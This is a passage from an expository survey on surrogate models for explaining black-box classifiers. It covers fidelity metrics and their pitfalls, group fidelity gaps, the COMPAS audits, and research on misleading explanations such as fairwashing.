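The program multiplies the weights of the covered positives by $e^{-\alpha}$ and those of the covered negatives by $e^{\alpha}$. With $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.05$, this halves the first group and doubles the second, so each group now weighs 0.10. Reusing the rule would gain nothing, and the next sample contains more of the examples that the existing rules get wrong.

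On seven tabular datasets with 1,200 training examples each, this rule-by-rule method averaged 22.4% error, compared with 24.8% when the same language model was asked for a whole classifier at once. The rule sets were short, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules across settings. Revision alone does not guarantee a good result. In a test on bank customers' questions, Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with RuleChef, another system that asks a language model to write rules and then fix their mistakes. RuleChef's error stayed above 34%, while CLIPPER's fell to 8%.

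Part of CLIPPER's success comes from the language model's general knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless codes, average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. CLIPPER could be adapted to copy a black box by replacing the true labels with the black box's answers, but general knowledge might then introduce errors. For example, the language model could write a rule that risk rises with age even if the black box predicts that it falls. Astra could see the names of the inputs and still found seven of the eight reversed risk factors, which suggests that querying can overcome this problem.

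In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) have the language model write features, which a decision tree then combines. In chess, a tree that tests one square at a time learns very little, but a short function that adds up the value of each side's pieces is immediately useful. One of their algorithms finds the leaf with the most training error, gives the language model the path to that leaf and, where possible, some examples from it, and asks for features that would separate those examples. TREPAN chooses leaves in much the same way, but counts disagreements with the network instead of errors against the true labels. A single chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code, so a person could read any one function but hardly the whole model.

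### Choosing queries under a budget

Astra could send a long list of invented patients in a single call, limited only by 60 seconds of running time and the length of the output. A commercial service might charge for each prediction, and a hospital that sends real records also risks exposing private information. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), by Nusrat and Nusrat, tested Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools. According to Liu and Yang, the model named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 small networks by reading their weights, but did worse when its queries were limited.

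Hoang, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *AID*, propose a way to spend a limited number of queries on likely disagreements. Their black box returns a probability for each disease. An input $x$ belongs to the disagreement region if

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{surrogate}}(c \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{black box}}(c \mid x)\big) > \zeta,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two probability distributions are and $\zeta$ is a threshold. If the black box gives a disease a probability of 90%, a surrogate that gives it 85% has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that gives it 50% has a divergence of about 0.51.

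AID can't calculate whether the surrogate and the black box disagree about a patient without querying the black box, so it trains a separate classifier to predict disagreement. The classifier learns from past queries, each labelled by whether the two models disagreed. It then picks out new patients on whom they probably disagree, AID queries the black box about those patients, and the surrogate learns from the answers. Because this changes the surrogate, AID has to train a new classifier for the next round. Choosing the patients about whom the surrogate is least certain would be simpler, but it would miss those on whom the surrogate is confidently wrong.

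Suppose the models disagree on 2% of patients. Then 500 random queries will find about 10 disagreements. If the models disagree on 40% of the patients the classifier chooses, 500 chosen queries will find 200. But the classifier learns from patients already used to train the surrogate, so it may underestimate disagreement among unfamiliar patients.

Hoang and colleagues also prove that choosing queries can greatly reduce the number needed. For the same bound on disagreement, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, random and chosen queries require

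$$k = \frac{1}{2\gamma^4}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q = \frac{r}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2r}{\delta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the black box's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on any input, and $r$ depends on $\gamma$ and on how well the surrogate fits. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a fitting error of 0.001, $r$ is about 1.03. The theorem then requires about 18,400 random queries or 190 chosen ones to keep disagreement below 3.4%.

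These numbers depend on strong assumptions. A gap of 0.1 means the black box never gives a probability between 45% and 55%. If it is nearly undecided about even one patient, $\gamma$ is almost zero and both requirements become very large. The proof also assumes that AID can sample from the true disagreement region, but in practice it has only the classifier's guesses about that region.

Hoang and colleagues tested AID on 46,433 hospital records, using a neural network that predicted death and ten diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the surrogate selects a small set of medical codes, 20 out of 1,000 in their case study, and combines them by logistic regression. A small neural network sets the weight of each code for each patient, so the surrogate isn't fully readable. With budgets of up to 5,000 queries, surrogates trained on chosen queries generally had higher and steadier AUROCs than those trained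 on random queries. But these AUROCs measure how well the surrogates predicted the patients' true outcomes, so they don't show whether choosing the queries produced a closer copy of the network.

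## What fidelity scores measure and what they miss

The systems described so far use different fidelity scores. Craven and Shavlik reported the share of matching answers, Trustee uses an F1 score, and Liu and Yang used R-squared for their stroke surrogates. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is a loss, so a lower value means a closer copy. A surrogate can score well on any of these measures and still mislead its reader.

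### Agreement, chance and R-squared

The agreement rate is most misleading when the network nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose it answers "yes" for 50 of 1,000 cases and "no" for the other 950. A surrogate that always answers "no" matches it 95% of the time but reveals nothing about why anyone gets a "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

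Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two models answered independently but each kept its overall rates of "yes" and "no".

| Surrogate | Agreement | Kappa | F1 for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Finds 30 of the 50 "yes" cases and adds 20 false ones | 96% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The agreement rates differ by one percentage point, but only the second surrogate has learnt anything about the "yes" cases.

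Kappa can also overstate fidelity, because it doesn't remove the agreement that two accurate models reach without either imitating the other. If half of all cases are truly "yes", and two models are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, they agree on 82% of cases and have a kappa of 0.64. A fairer baseline for a surrogate is a model of the same type and size trained on the true labels. Its agreement with the network shows how much of the surrogate's agreement comes from the task being easy.

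When the network outputs a number, such as a risk, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (h(x_i)-g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (h(x_i)-\bar h)^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the network's average output. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) uses it to rate surrogate trees. R-squared gives credit for reproducing large differences between cases, but decisions often depend on small differences near a threshold. Suppose a network gives 450 applicants a score of 0, 450 a score of 1 and the remaining 100 a score of 0.55, and a lender approves anyone above 0.5. A surrogate that copies the 900 clear cases exactly but gives the other 100 a score of 0.45 has an R-squared of 0.996. It also reverses the decision for one applicant in ten.

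### Averages that hide a group

If a surrogate disagrees with the network about 80 of 1,000 people, its fidelity is 92%. But if 50 of those disagreements fall in a group of 100, fidelity is 96.7% for the other 900 people and only 50% for that group, which is no better than random guessing on a yes-or-no decision.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps on four datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each dataset, then imitated each model using local methods and two global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model. The table shows how far fidelity (here, the agreement rate) for the worst-served group fell below the average when the black box was a neural network.

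| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 points | 13.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 points | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |

The bar-exam gaps are very large, while most of the others are about one point. Average fidelity was above 85% for every local explanation model, so the bar-exam gaps don't show up in the averages.

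The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. With two groups, the distance between the lower group's fidelity and the average equals the higher group's share of the data multiplied by the difference between the two groups. For LIME on the income data, the lower group was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below the higher group, so the higher group made up about a third of the data and the lower group about two thirds. The same calculation gives about the same shares for both global surrogates.

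The choice of measure can also hide a gap in fidelity between groups. When a tree imitated a logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care, its agreement rate differed between the sexes by only 1.2 points, but its AUROC, measured against the black box's predictions, differed by 8.1 points. Deaths are rare in these data, so a surrogate can match most predictions in both groups without ranking the patients well in either.

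These gaps matter to anyone who reads a surrogate to judge whether the black box treats groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, for groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{gap}(g) - \text{gap}(h) = \bar e_a - \bar e_b,$$

where the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive answers, and $\bar e$ is the average of $g(x)-h(x)$ within a group. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If the surrogate wrongly refuses 5% of the men and wrongly approves 10% of the women, it approves 55% and 50%. Its fidelity is at least 90% for both groups, yet it shrinks a 20-point gap to 5 points. (Someone could also arrange this on purpose.) If the wrong approvals and wrong refusals within each group cancelled out, the gap would stay at 20 points, so an auditor should check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

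Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by training a linear copy, finding the training examples where it disagreed with the black box, repeating those examples and training a second copy. For LIME and neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points remained. As *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) points out, the improvement was limited to those datasets and to neural networks. Giving each group equal weight when training the surrogate tree did not reliably help, and for the logistic regression on intensive-care data it made the gap much worse.

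Retraining the bar-exam network to treat groups more equally narrowed the gap between groups in the tree's agreement rate from 7.4 points to 0.8, but widened the gap in AUROC from 5.8 to 7.0. Another test used only features that carried no information about race. Every model then gave all students the same answer, so the gaps were zero only because a constant answer is trivial to copy.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) extends the question to text classifiers, using pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered words. It also considers whether explanations for one gender are more complex or change more when the input changes slightly. Explanations could be equally faithful for both groups but harder for one of them to use.

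### The score depends on the test inputs

A fidelity score describes how closely two models agree on a particular set of inputs. If the network outputs "no" for all of those inputs, a surrogate that always outputs "no" scores 100%. *ReasonX* gives a real example with local surrogate trees. When the altered copies of a case stayed too close to the original, they never crossed the network's decision boundary. The tree could match the network closely on those copies and still not show what change would reverse the decision.

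Inputs selected because the models disagree on them are useful for training, but not for measuring fidelity in use. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on 500 of the 10,000 inputs it will receive, and a search finds 200 of those. If a revision fixes all 200 but causes 50 new disagreements elsewhere, fidelity on the selected inputs rises from 0% to 100%, while fidelity on all 10,000 rises only from 95% to 96.5%.

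Repeated testing can inflate a score even when the test inputs start as a random sample. For example, Trustee keeps the best of 50 trees. If each tree matched the classifier on 90% of inputs and had its own random test set of 900, the highest score would be about 92% by chance. Trustee also duplicates disagreements in its pool, so later test sets contain too many difficult inputs, which lowers the score. They also contain some inputs whose duplicates are in the training set, which raises it. The resulting score is good enough for comparing trees but is not an estimate of fidelity on new traffic.

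The solution is to set aside a random sample of inputs from the intended setting, keep it out of every round of refinement, and use it once at the end. With 1,000 inputs and a score of 92%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points. For a group with only 100 of those inputs and a score of 50%, it is about 10 points, so an auditor may want to test extra inputs from small groups. The auditor then has to weight each group's score by its real share of inputs to get the overall score. In the example above, that is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 96.7% = 92%.

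Old counterexamples are still worth keeping. Running them again after each revision shows whether the surrogate has lost something it had already learnt.

### A close copy that predicts badly

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied linear surrogates of networks that predict a number. A network's linearity score is the R-squared between its outputs and those of the linear model that best imitates it. A score near 1 means the network behaves almost like a linear formula, whether or not the true relationship is linear.

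The first test used synthetic data from $y = x\sin x$ plus noise, which no straight line fits well. The second used medical insurance costs. The last three columns give each model's R-squared against the true values.

| Data | Linearity score | Linear model trained on the data | Network | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

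On the synthetic data, the score correctly indicates that a linear surrogate is useless. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but predicts costs worse than a linear model trained without the network. Eshbaugh's summary mentions several such cases, but the published results include only this one.

The 0.11 difference between the two linear models is surprisingly large. With least squares, the surrogate equals the direct linear model minus the best linear fit to the network's errors. On a single large sample, its loss of R-squared is therefore the part of the network's error that follows a linear trend. The network's total error is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so about 85% of it would have to be linear, and a linear correction would raise the network's R-squared to about 0.98. A trained network seems unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. A small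 test set or differences in how the models were fitted may account for much of the result, and Eshbaugh gives no uncertainty for it. The same reasoning supports a weaker version of the claim, since a linear surrogate can never predict better than a linear model trained directly on the outcomes when both are scored on the data used for fitting.

Fidelity and accuracy can change separately, as the third dataset, California house prices, shows. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and tested them on that range and on both extremes. The linearity score fell to 0.289 for the lowest incomes but was about 0.65 for both the middle and highest incomes. The surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network on middle incomes but more accurate on the highest, where the network's predictions were much worse than in the middle range. A stable fidelity score therefore doesn't show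 that either model still works on unfamiliar inputs.

### Matching answers, reasons and internal responses

The Trustee tree that copied a VPN detector matched all of the detector's answers, but altering the three bytes the tree relied on had no effect on the detector. Altering an input in the same way for both models and comparing how they respond would be a stricter test of fidelity.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out four levels of such tests. Their surrogates are open language models whose internal values researchers can inspect, and their targets include closed models available only through an online service. These surrogates are not small readable models, and nobody trained them to imitate the targets. The levels still help to distinguish claims that people make about any surrogate:

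- Prediction fidelity compares the models' log-odds for an answer.
- Attribution fidelity removes part of the input and compares how much each model's log-odds change.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares how the models' internal values respond to the same removal, or which parts of the input their attention weights favour.
- Cross-level fidelity tests whether the surrogate's internal values predict the target's response to the removal.

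All the comparisons except the multi-class ones use squared correlation, which stays the same when the surrogate's outputs are shifted or rescaled. A surrogate that always gave half the target's log-odds would get a perfect score, even though it would turn a probability of 88% into 73%.

The main experiment used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage, and compared eleven models. Removing one sentence at a time gave these medians over pairs of models:

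| Comparison | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Change in log-odds after a removal | 0.451 |
| Average attention weights | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 |
| Alignment of the internal change with the answer | 0.201 |
| One model's attention against another's change in log-odds | 0.002 |

Models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median agreement on changes in log-odds to 0.168, while the median agreement on answers stayed at 0.719. Attention weights were the most similar across models, but they were almost no help in predicting which sentences affected the answer. High agreement on an internal measurement is therefore weak evidence that two models work in the same way, unless the measurement also predicts what happens when the input changes.

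Pooling "yes" and "no" questions accounts for part of the difference between answers and attributions. Most models give high log-odds when the true answer is "yes" and low log-odds when it is "no", so their log-odds correlate strongly even if the models agree on little else. Among "yes" questions alone, the median correlations were much closer, at 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for attributions. Among "yes" questions that both models got right, the median was lower for log-odds (0.214) than for attributions (0.559), though selecting those questions restricts the range of log-odds, which itself lowers their correlation. As with kappa, agreement on easy distinctions can be mistaken for broader agreement.

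The averages also hide cases where a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. In the third of questions where Qwen depended most heavily on one sentence, it picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have worked 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the other two-thirds, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time. Its confidence in the answer did not help identify the questions where it explained GPT-4o well.

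Only the mechanistic and cross-level tests need access to the black box's internals. Anyone who can query the black box can measure a decision tree's attribution fidelity by changing one feature at a time and comparing the two models' responses. The changed inputs may be unrealistic, as with TREPAN's artificial inputs.

### When the original doesn't agree with itself

Language models often choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers, and no copy can match every one. The natural baseline for a copy's fidelity score is how often the original repeats its own answer.

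Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, made this comparison for a simulated stock market in which 200 agents, all run by a language model, decide whether to buy or sell. The copy is a neural network with 13.2 million parameters, so it is cheap to run but not readable. For each of 1,998 recorded decisions, the researchers ran the language model about 20 more times on the same information. They then calculated

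$$R = \frac{\text{copy's agreement with the recorded decisions}}{\text{original's agreement with the recorded decisions when run again}}.$$

Both agreement scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the agreement rates for "buy" and "sell". For one score, the copy and the original both received the original's recorded analysis of the day, while for the other, each first produced a new analysis.

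| Information | Copy | Original, run again | R | R for a constant answer | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded analysis | 0.910 | 0.937 | 97.1% | 53.4% | 93.8% |
| New analysis | 0.725 | 0.786 | 92.3% | 63.6% | 78.8% |

This comparison is fairer to the copy than raw agreement because it takes into account that the original scores only 0.786, not far above the copy's 0.725. But $R$ also makes a weak copy look better than it is. A copy that always answers "buy" has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so its $R$ is 0.5/0.786, or 63.6%. The last column avoids this by subtracting 0.5 from both agreements before dividing. By that measure, the copy's result with a new analysis is much less impressive.

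A copy can agree with the original more often than the original agrees with itself, so self-agreement isn't a strict ceiling either. Suppose the original answers "buy" 70% of the time for a certain input and "sell" 30% of the time. Two runs of it agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, but a copy that always answers "buy" agrees with a single run 70% of the time, for a ratio of 1.21. The copy scores well by removing the original's randomness, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know how unpredictable the original is. To test for this, Niu and colleagues also compared the copy's stated probabilities with how often the original chose each answer over repeated runs.

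### Would another sample give another tree?

As with Trustee's trees, two surrogates can give nearly identical answers while testing different features. If age and years of employment rise together, a tree can use either with almost the same results. A fidelity score can't show which one the next tree trained would use.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, explain why this happens so easily. When two tests are nearly equally good, a small change in the sample can decide which comes first, and every later test depends on that choice. Their algorithm keeps generating artificial inputs for the black box to label until the same test would probably be chosen again on a new sample. They warn that many published surrogate trees may owe their structure largely to the particular sample used. An unstable structure does little harm if the tree will replace the black box, because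 the tree then makes the decisions, but a reader who wants to learn about the black box needs a structure that would appear again on a new sample.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the idea to rule lists and formulas. They generate many candidate surrogates, group those with the same structure and compare the best candidate from each group. If the best has an average loss that is lower than a rival's by $d$, and the difference in loss varies between inputs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of artificial inputs has to exceed

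$$n = \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

to keep the chance of the rival winning on a new sample below $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. If $\sigma = 0.3$ and $d = 0.01$, about 4,900 inputs are enough. If $d = 0.001$, the requirement is about 487,000. The method adds up the risk from all rivals and stops at a maximum sample size, so close contests may remain unsettled.

*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) proves that each test in a surrogate tree settles on a single choice as the number of artificial inputs grows. The proof assumes that one test is best and that the inputs are spread evenly over the range of the data. In practice, the algorithm chooses each test about 100 times on new samples and keeps the most common result. On a simulated problem with two features, eight of the tree's nine tests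 used the same feature every time, and the ninth did so 97% of the time.

Only the tests near the top of these trees get this treatment. An ordinary algorithm grows the large subtrees below them, which nobody is expected to read. In the tree that copied a random forest predicting Boston house prices, the readable tests accounted for 74.5% of the whole tree's improvement in fit. In the tree that copied a support vector machine trained on the same data, they accounted for only 26.3%, so most of what that tree had copied was in the unread subtrees. Two of that tree's branches also contained no real houses, because the artificial inputs were spread evenly.

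All three methods hold the black box fixed. If someone retrained it on slightly different data, even a perfectly stable procedure could produce a different tree. The two Boston models show how much the trees can differ, since air pollution was prominent in the forest's tree and crime in the other. A hospital that updates its model every year would need to extract a new surrogate each time, and differences between the old and new trees might not reflect any change in its patients.

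### Surrogates that match exactly

A surrogate can match some black boxes exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts a random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input.

This works because a forest made of ordinary trees changes its answer only at the thresholds in its tests. These thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the answer is constant inside each one. Eight features with five thresholds each give $6^8$ boxes, or about 1.7 million. The algorithm finds the best tree for a large region by trying each threshold as the first test and combining the best trees for the two parts. It stores the results for smaller regions to avoid solving them again, and it skips thresholds that can't improve the answer. The problem is NP-hard, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

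Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives average leaf counts.

| Data | Forest | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Reoffending | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
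| Pulsars | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| All six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

The pulsar tree is short enough to read and is guaranteed to match its forest exactly, which cannot be established from a fidelity score. For breast cancer, even the exact tree with the fewest leaves has 890 leaves, although the forest it copies is small. Researchers often use forests with hundreds of deeper trees.

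Many of the extra leaves describe inputs that never occur, such as pregnant men. Pruning removes any test that has no training examples on one side. This doesn't change any answer on the training data, so the pruned tree still has 100% fidelity there. For breast cancer, pruning removed about 98% of the leaves, which shows that a perfect score on the available data can leave much of a model's behaviour untested. The pruned tree was 94.6% accurate on held-out patients and the forest was 95.3% accurate, so the two disagreed on at least some real cases.

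A faster version of the algorithm keeps the guarantee but may not find the smallest tree. It took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 234 seconds for the version that minimizes the number of leaves, and its trees had about 20% more leaves. Both versions need the forest's thresholds, so an auditor who can only submit queries can't use either. Vidal and colleagues think neural networks generally can't be copied exactly, because their decision boundaries don't follow a grid of thresholds.

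## When a close copy gave a false account

Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10, to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret, so outsiders who want to know which factors affect the scores have to fit their own models to them. Several groups did this with records from Broward County, Florida, and they disagreed about whether the score depends on race.

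### ProPublica's regression

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict who had scored 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk. The inputs were race, sex, age group (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

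The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477 (standard error 0.069), which multiplies the odds of a higher score by $e^{0.477} = 1.61$. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure matches the regression's prediction for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. His chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. For someone whose chance would otherwise be 50%, the coefficient raises it to 62%, a relative increase of 23%.

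The regression is an unusual surrogate because one of its inputs, later reoffending, didn't exist when COMPAS produced the scores. It also copies COMPAS only loosely. The published fit statistics imply that it gave defendants' actual categories a geometric mean probability of about 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

ProPublica also compared error rates, which doesn't require a surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants received a higher score. Among those who did, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants received a low score.

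### How a poor model of age can look like race

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that the three broad age groups in ProPublica's regression poorly approximate how COMPAS uses age. The median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle group, so the regression treats them the same. The paper's 2018 preprint had wrongly described ProPublica's regression as linear in age.

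Suppose a score ignores race and falls by 0.05 for each year of age. If the black defendants in the middle age group are 32 on average and the white defendants 35, the black defendants' scores will be 0.15 higher on average. A regression that uses race and age group but not exact age will attribute this difference to race.

Rudin and colleagues estimated the real effect of age from the lowest scores. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, only current age and age at first arrest can lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal record and no other risk factors. The formula in the guide multiplies age by a fixed weight, so these lowest scores should lie on a straight line, but they formed a curve. The general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year up to about 50, and 0.021 a year after that. On this curve,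 the six years between the two median ages lower the raw score, from which Northpointe calculates the 1-to-10 score, by about 0.34 points.

The curve for violent reoffending is steeper. An 18-year-old's score is about 0.92 points higher than a 24-year-old's, yet ProPublica put both in the same age group.

Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was informal and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this as a sign that the company does transform age.

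They also tested whether race helps predict what remains of the general score after subtracting the age curve. They trained four types of model on criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

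However, a small change in average error can hide a larger difference between groups. If two groups of equal size differ by $d$ and the other inputs reveal nothing about group membership, leaving group membership out of the model raises the mean squared error by $d^2/4$. By this formula, the linear model's improvement corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 points, as much as four years of age makes on the steepest part of the researchers' curve.

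Even a difference of that size would not show that COMPAS uses race. ProPublica reported that the questionnaire doesn't ask about it. The general score also draws on 22 questions about work, education and drug use, whose answers are not in the available data. If those answers differ between racial groups, race will help predict the score without being one of its inputs.

ProPublica's regression therefore supports only the claim that black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants in the same broad age group with similar recorded histories. Rudin and colleagues give a good reason to think that age accounts for some of the difference, but don't show that it accounts for all of it. A more direct test would be to put their age curve into ProPublica's regression and see how far the coefficient of 0.477 falls.

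Age also accounts for only part of the gap in error rates. In the preprint, Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Among people who weren't rearrested, the rule wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was about 21 points.

### Distill-and-Compare

An auditor who can't query a black box may still have a record of its scores and the outcomes that followed. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) use such records to train two readable models on the same people and features. The mimic model predicts the black box's scores, and the outcome model predicts the outcomes. Each model adds up a separate curve for each feature and, optionally, terms for pairs of features, like the explainable boosting machines in the stroke study, so the auditor can subtract one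 model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic's curve for age is higher at 50 than the outcome model's, the black box assigns 50-year-olds more risk than the outcomes justify.

The two models must be on a common scale to be compared, so Tan and colleagues first transformed any score that did not rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. They did not need to transform the COMPAS score.

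They checked the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three features. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the 16 features in the data, and the mimic model gave importance only to those eight. The outcome model also used the other eight, including race and sex, so the mimic had not simply picked up whatever predicted shootings.

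On COMPAS, the two models agreed closely about the number of prior offences and about ages 20 to 70. They differed on several other points:

- The mimic gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcomes suggested that their risk was the highest.
- It gave African-American defendants a higher risk than the outcomes justified, and white defendants a lower one.
- It gave women a higher risk than the outcomes justified, and men a lower one.

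Some of these differences are based on few cases. Only 3% of the sample were aged 18 to 20, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues also warn that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

They devised a test for whether the data lack important features. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the model that predicts the score and the model that predicts the outcome should make larger errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors had a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.13. The correlation was close to zero for the other three scores they audited. The test can't detect a feature that affects the score but doesn't help predict reoffending, though an auditor would especially want to find such a feature.

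Other evidence suggests that something is missing. The mimic's typical error was 2.0 points on the 10-point scale, and a random forest did no better. If all ten scores were equally common, an error of that size would leave about half the variation unexplained. Training on an extra 3,000 people reduced the error only to 1.98, so a shortage of examples was not the main problem.

Rudin and colleagues object that a mimic trained on incomplete data may use age to stand in for missing survey answers. In their own curve, age contributes most to the score for the youngest defendants, whereas in the mimic's curve its contribution was low for 18- and 19-year-olds. The same objection applies to the mimic's race curve, since race may also stand in for missing answers. The method worked on the Chicago score, where the data included all eight features that the police said they used.

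### Rules that leave out race

The COMPAS surrogates may have been wrong only because they fitted poorly. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that a copy can mislead people even when it matches the black box on about 98% of cases.

The researchers asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 features a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students most wanted, and was 83.3% accurate. This model served as the black box, but it was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and find out whether they would trust it.

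To copy the black box, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE, a program that chooses if-then rules from a large pool of candidates. MUSE normally rewards a rule set for matching the black box and for being simple. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a feature they wanted to hide, and added a reward for each desired feature that appeared. They made three copies this way and measured their fidelity on held-out cases.

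In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the black box or one of the copies, chosen at random. The study tested whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail and court history appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The black box | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First copy | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
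| Second copy | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third copy | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The third copy raised trust nearly tenfold, although the model behind it was the same. Fidelity can't explain the difference, because the second copy was the most faithful and earned almost no trust. In their written reasons, the students mostly cited whether race and gender appeared in the copy. They took the absence of those features as evidence that the model didn't use them, though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

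Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to produce such a large gap. The study doesn't show whether experienced judges would make the same mistake.

The other six students could ask MUSE for different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This suggests that letting people choose what to ask may help, but with six people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%.

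### Fairwashing

A company could also search for a copy that makes its decisions look fairer than they are. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the term in their title for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program, LaundryML, to show how easily someone could do it. The program looks for a rule list that minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{disagreement} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

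Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the black box give different decisions. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. After finding the best list, LaundryML removes one of its conditions from the pool of candidates and searches again. Repeating this produces a collection of rule lists, and a dishonest company can pick the most convenient one.

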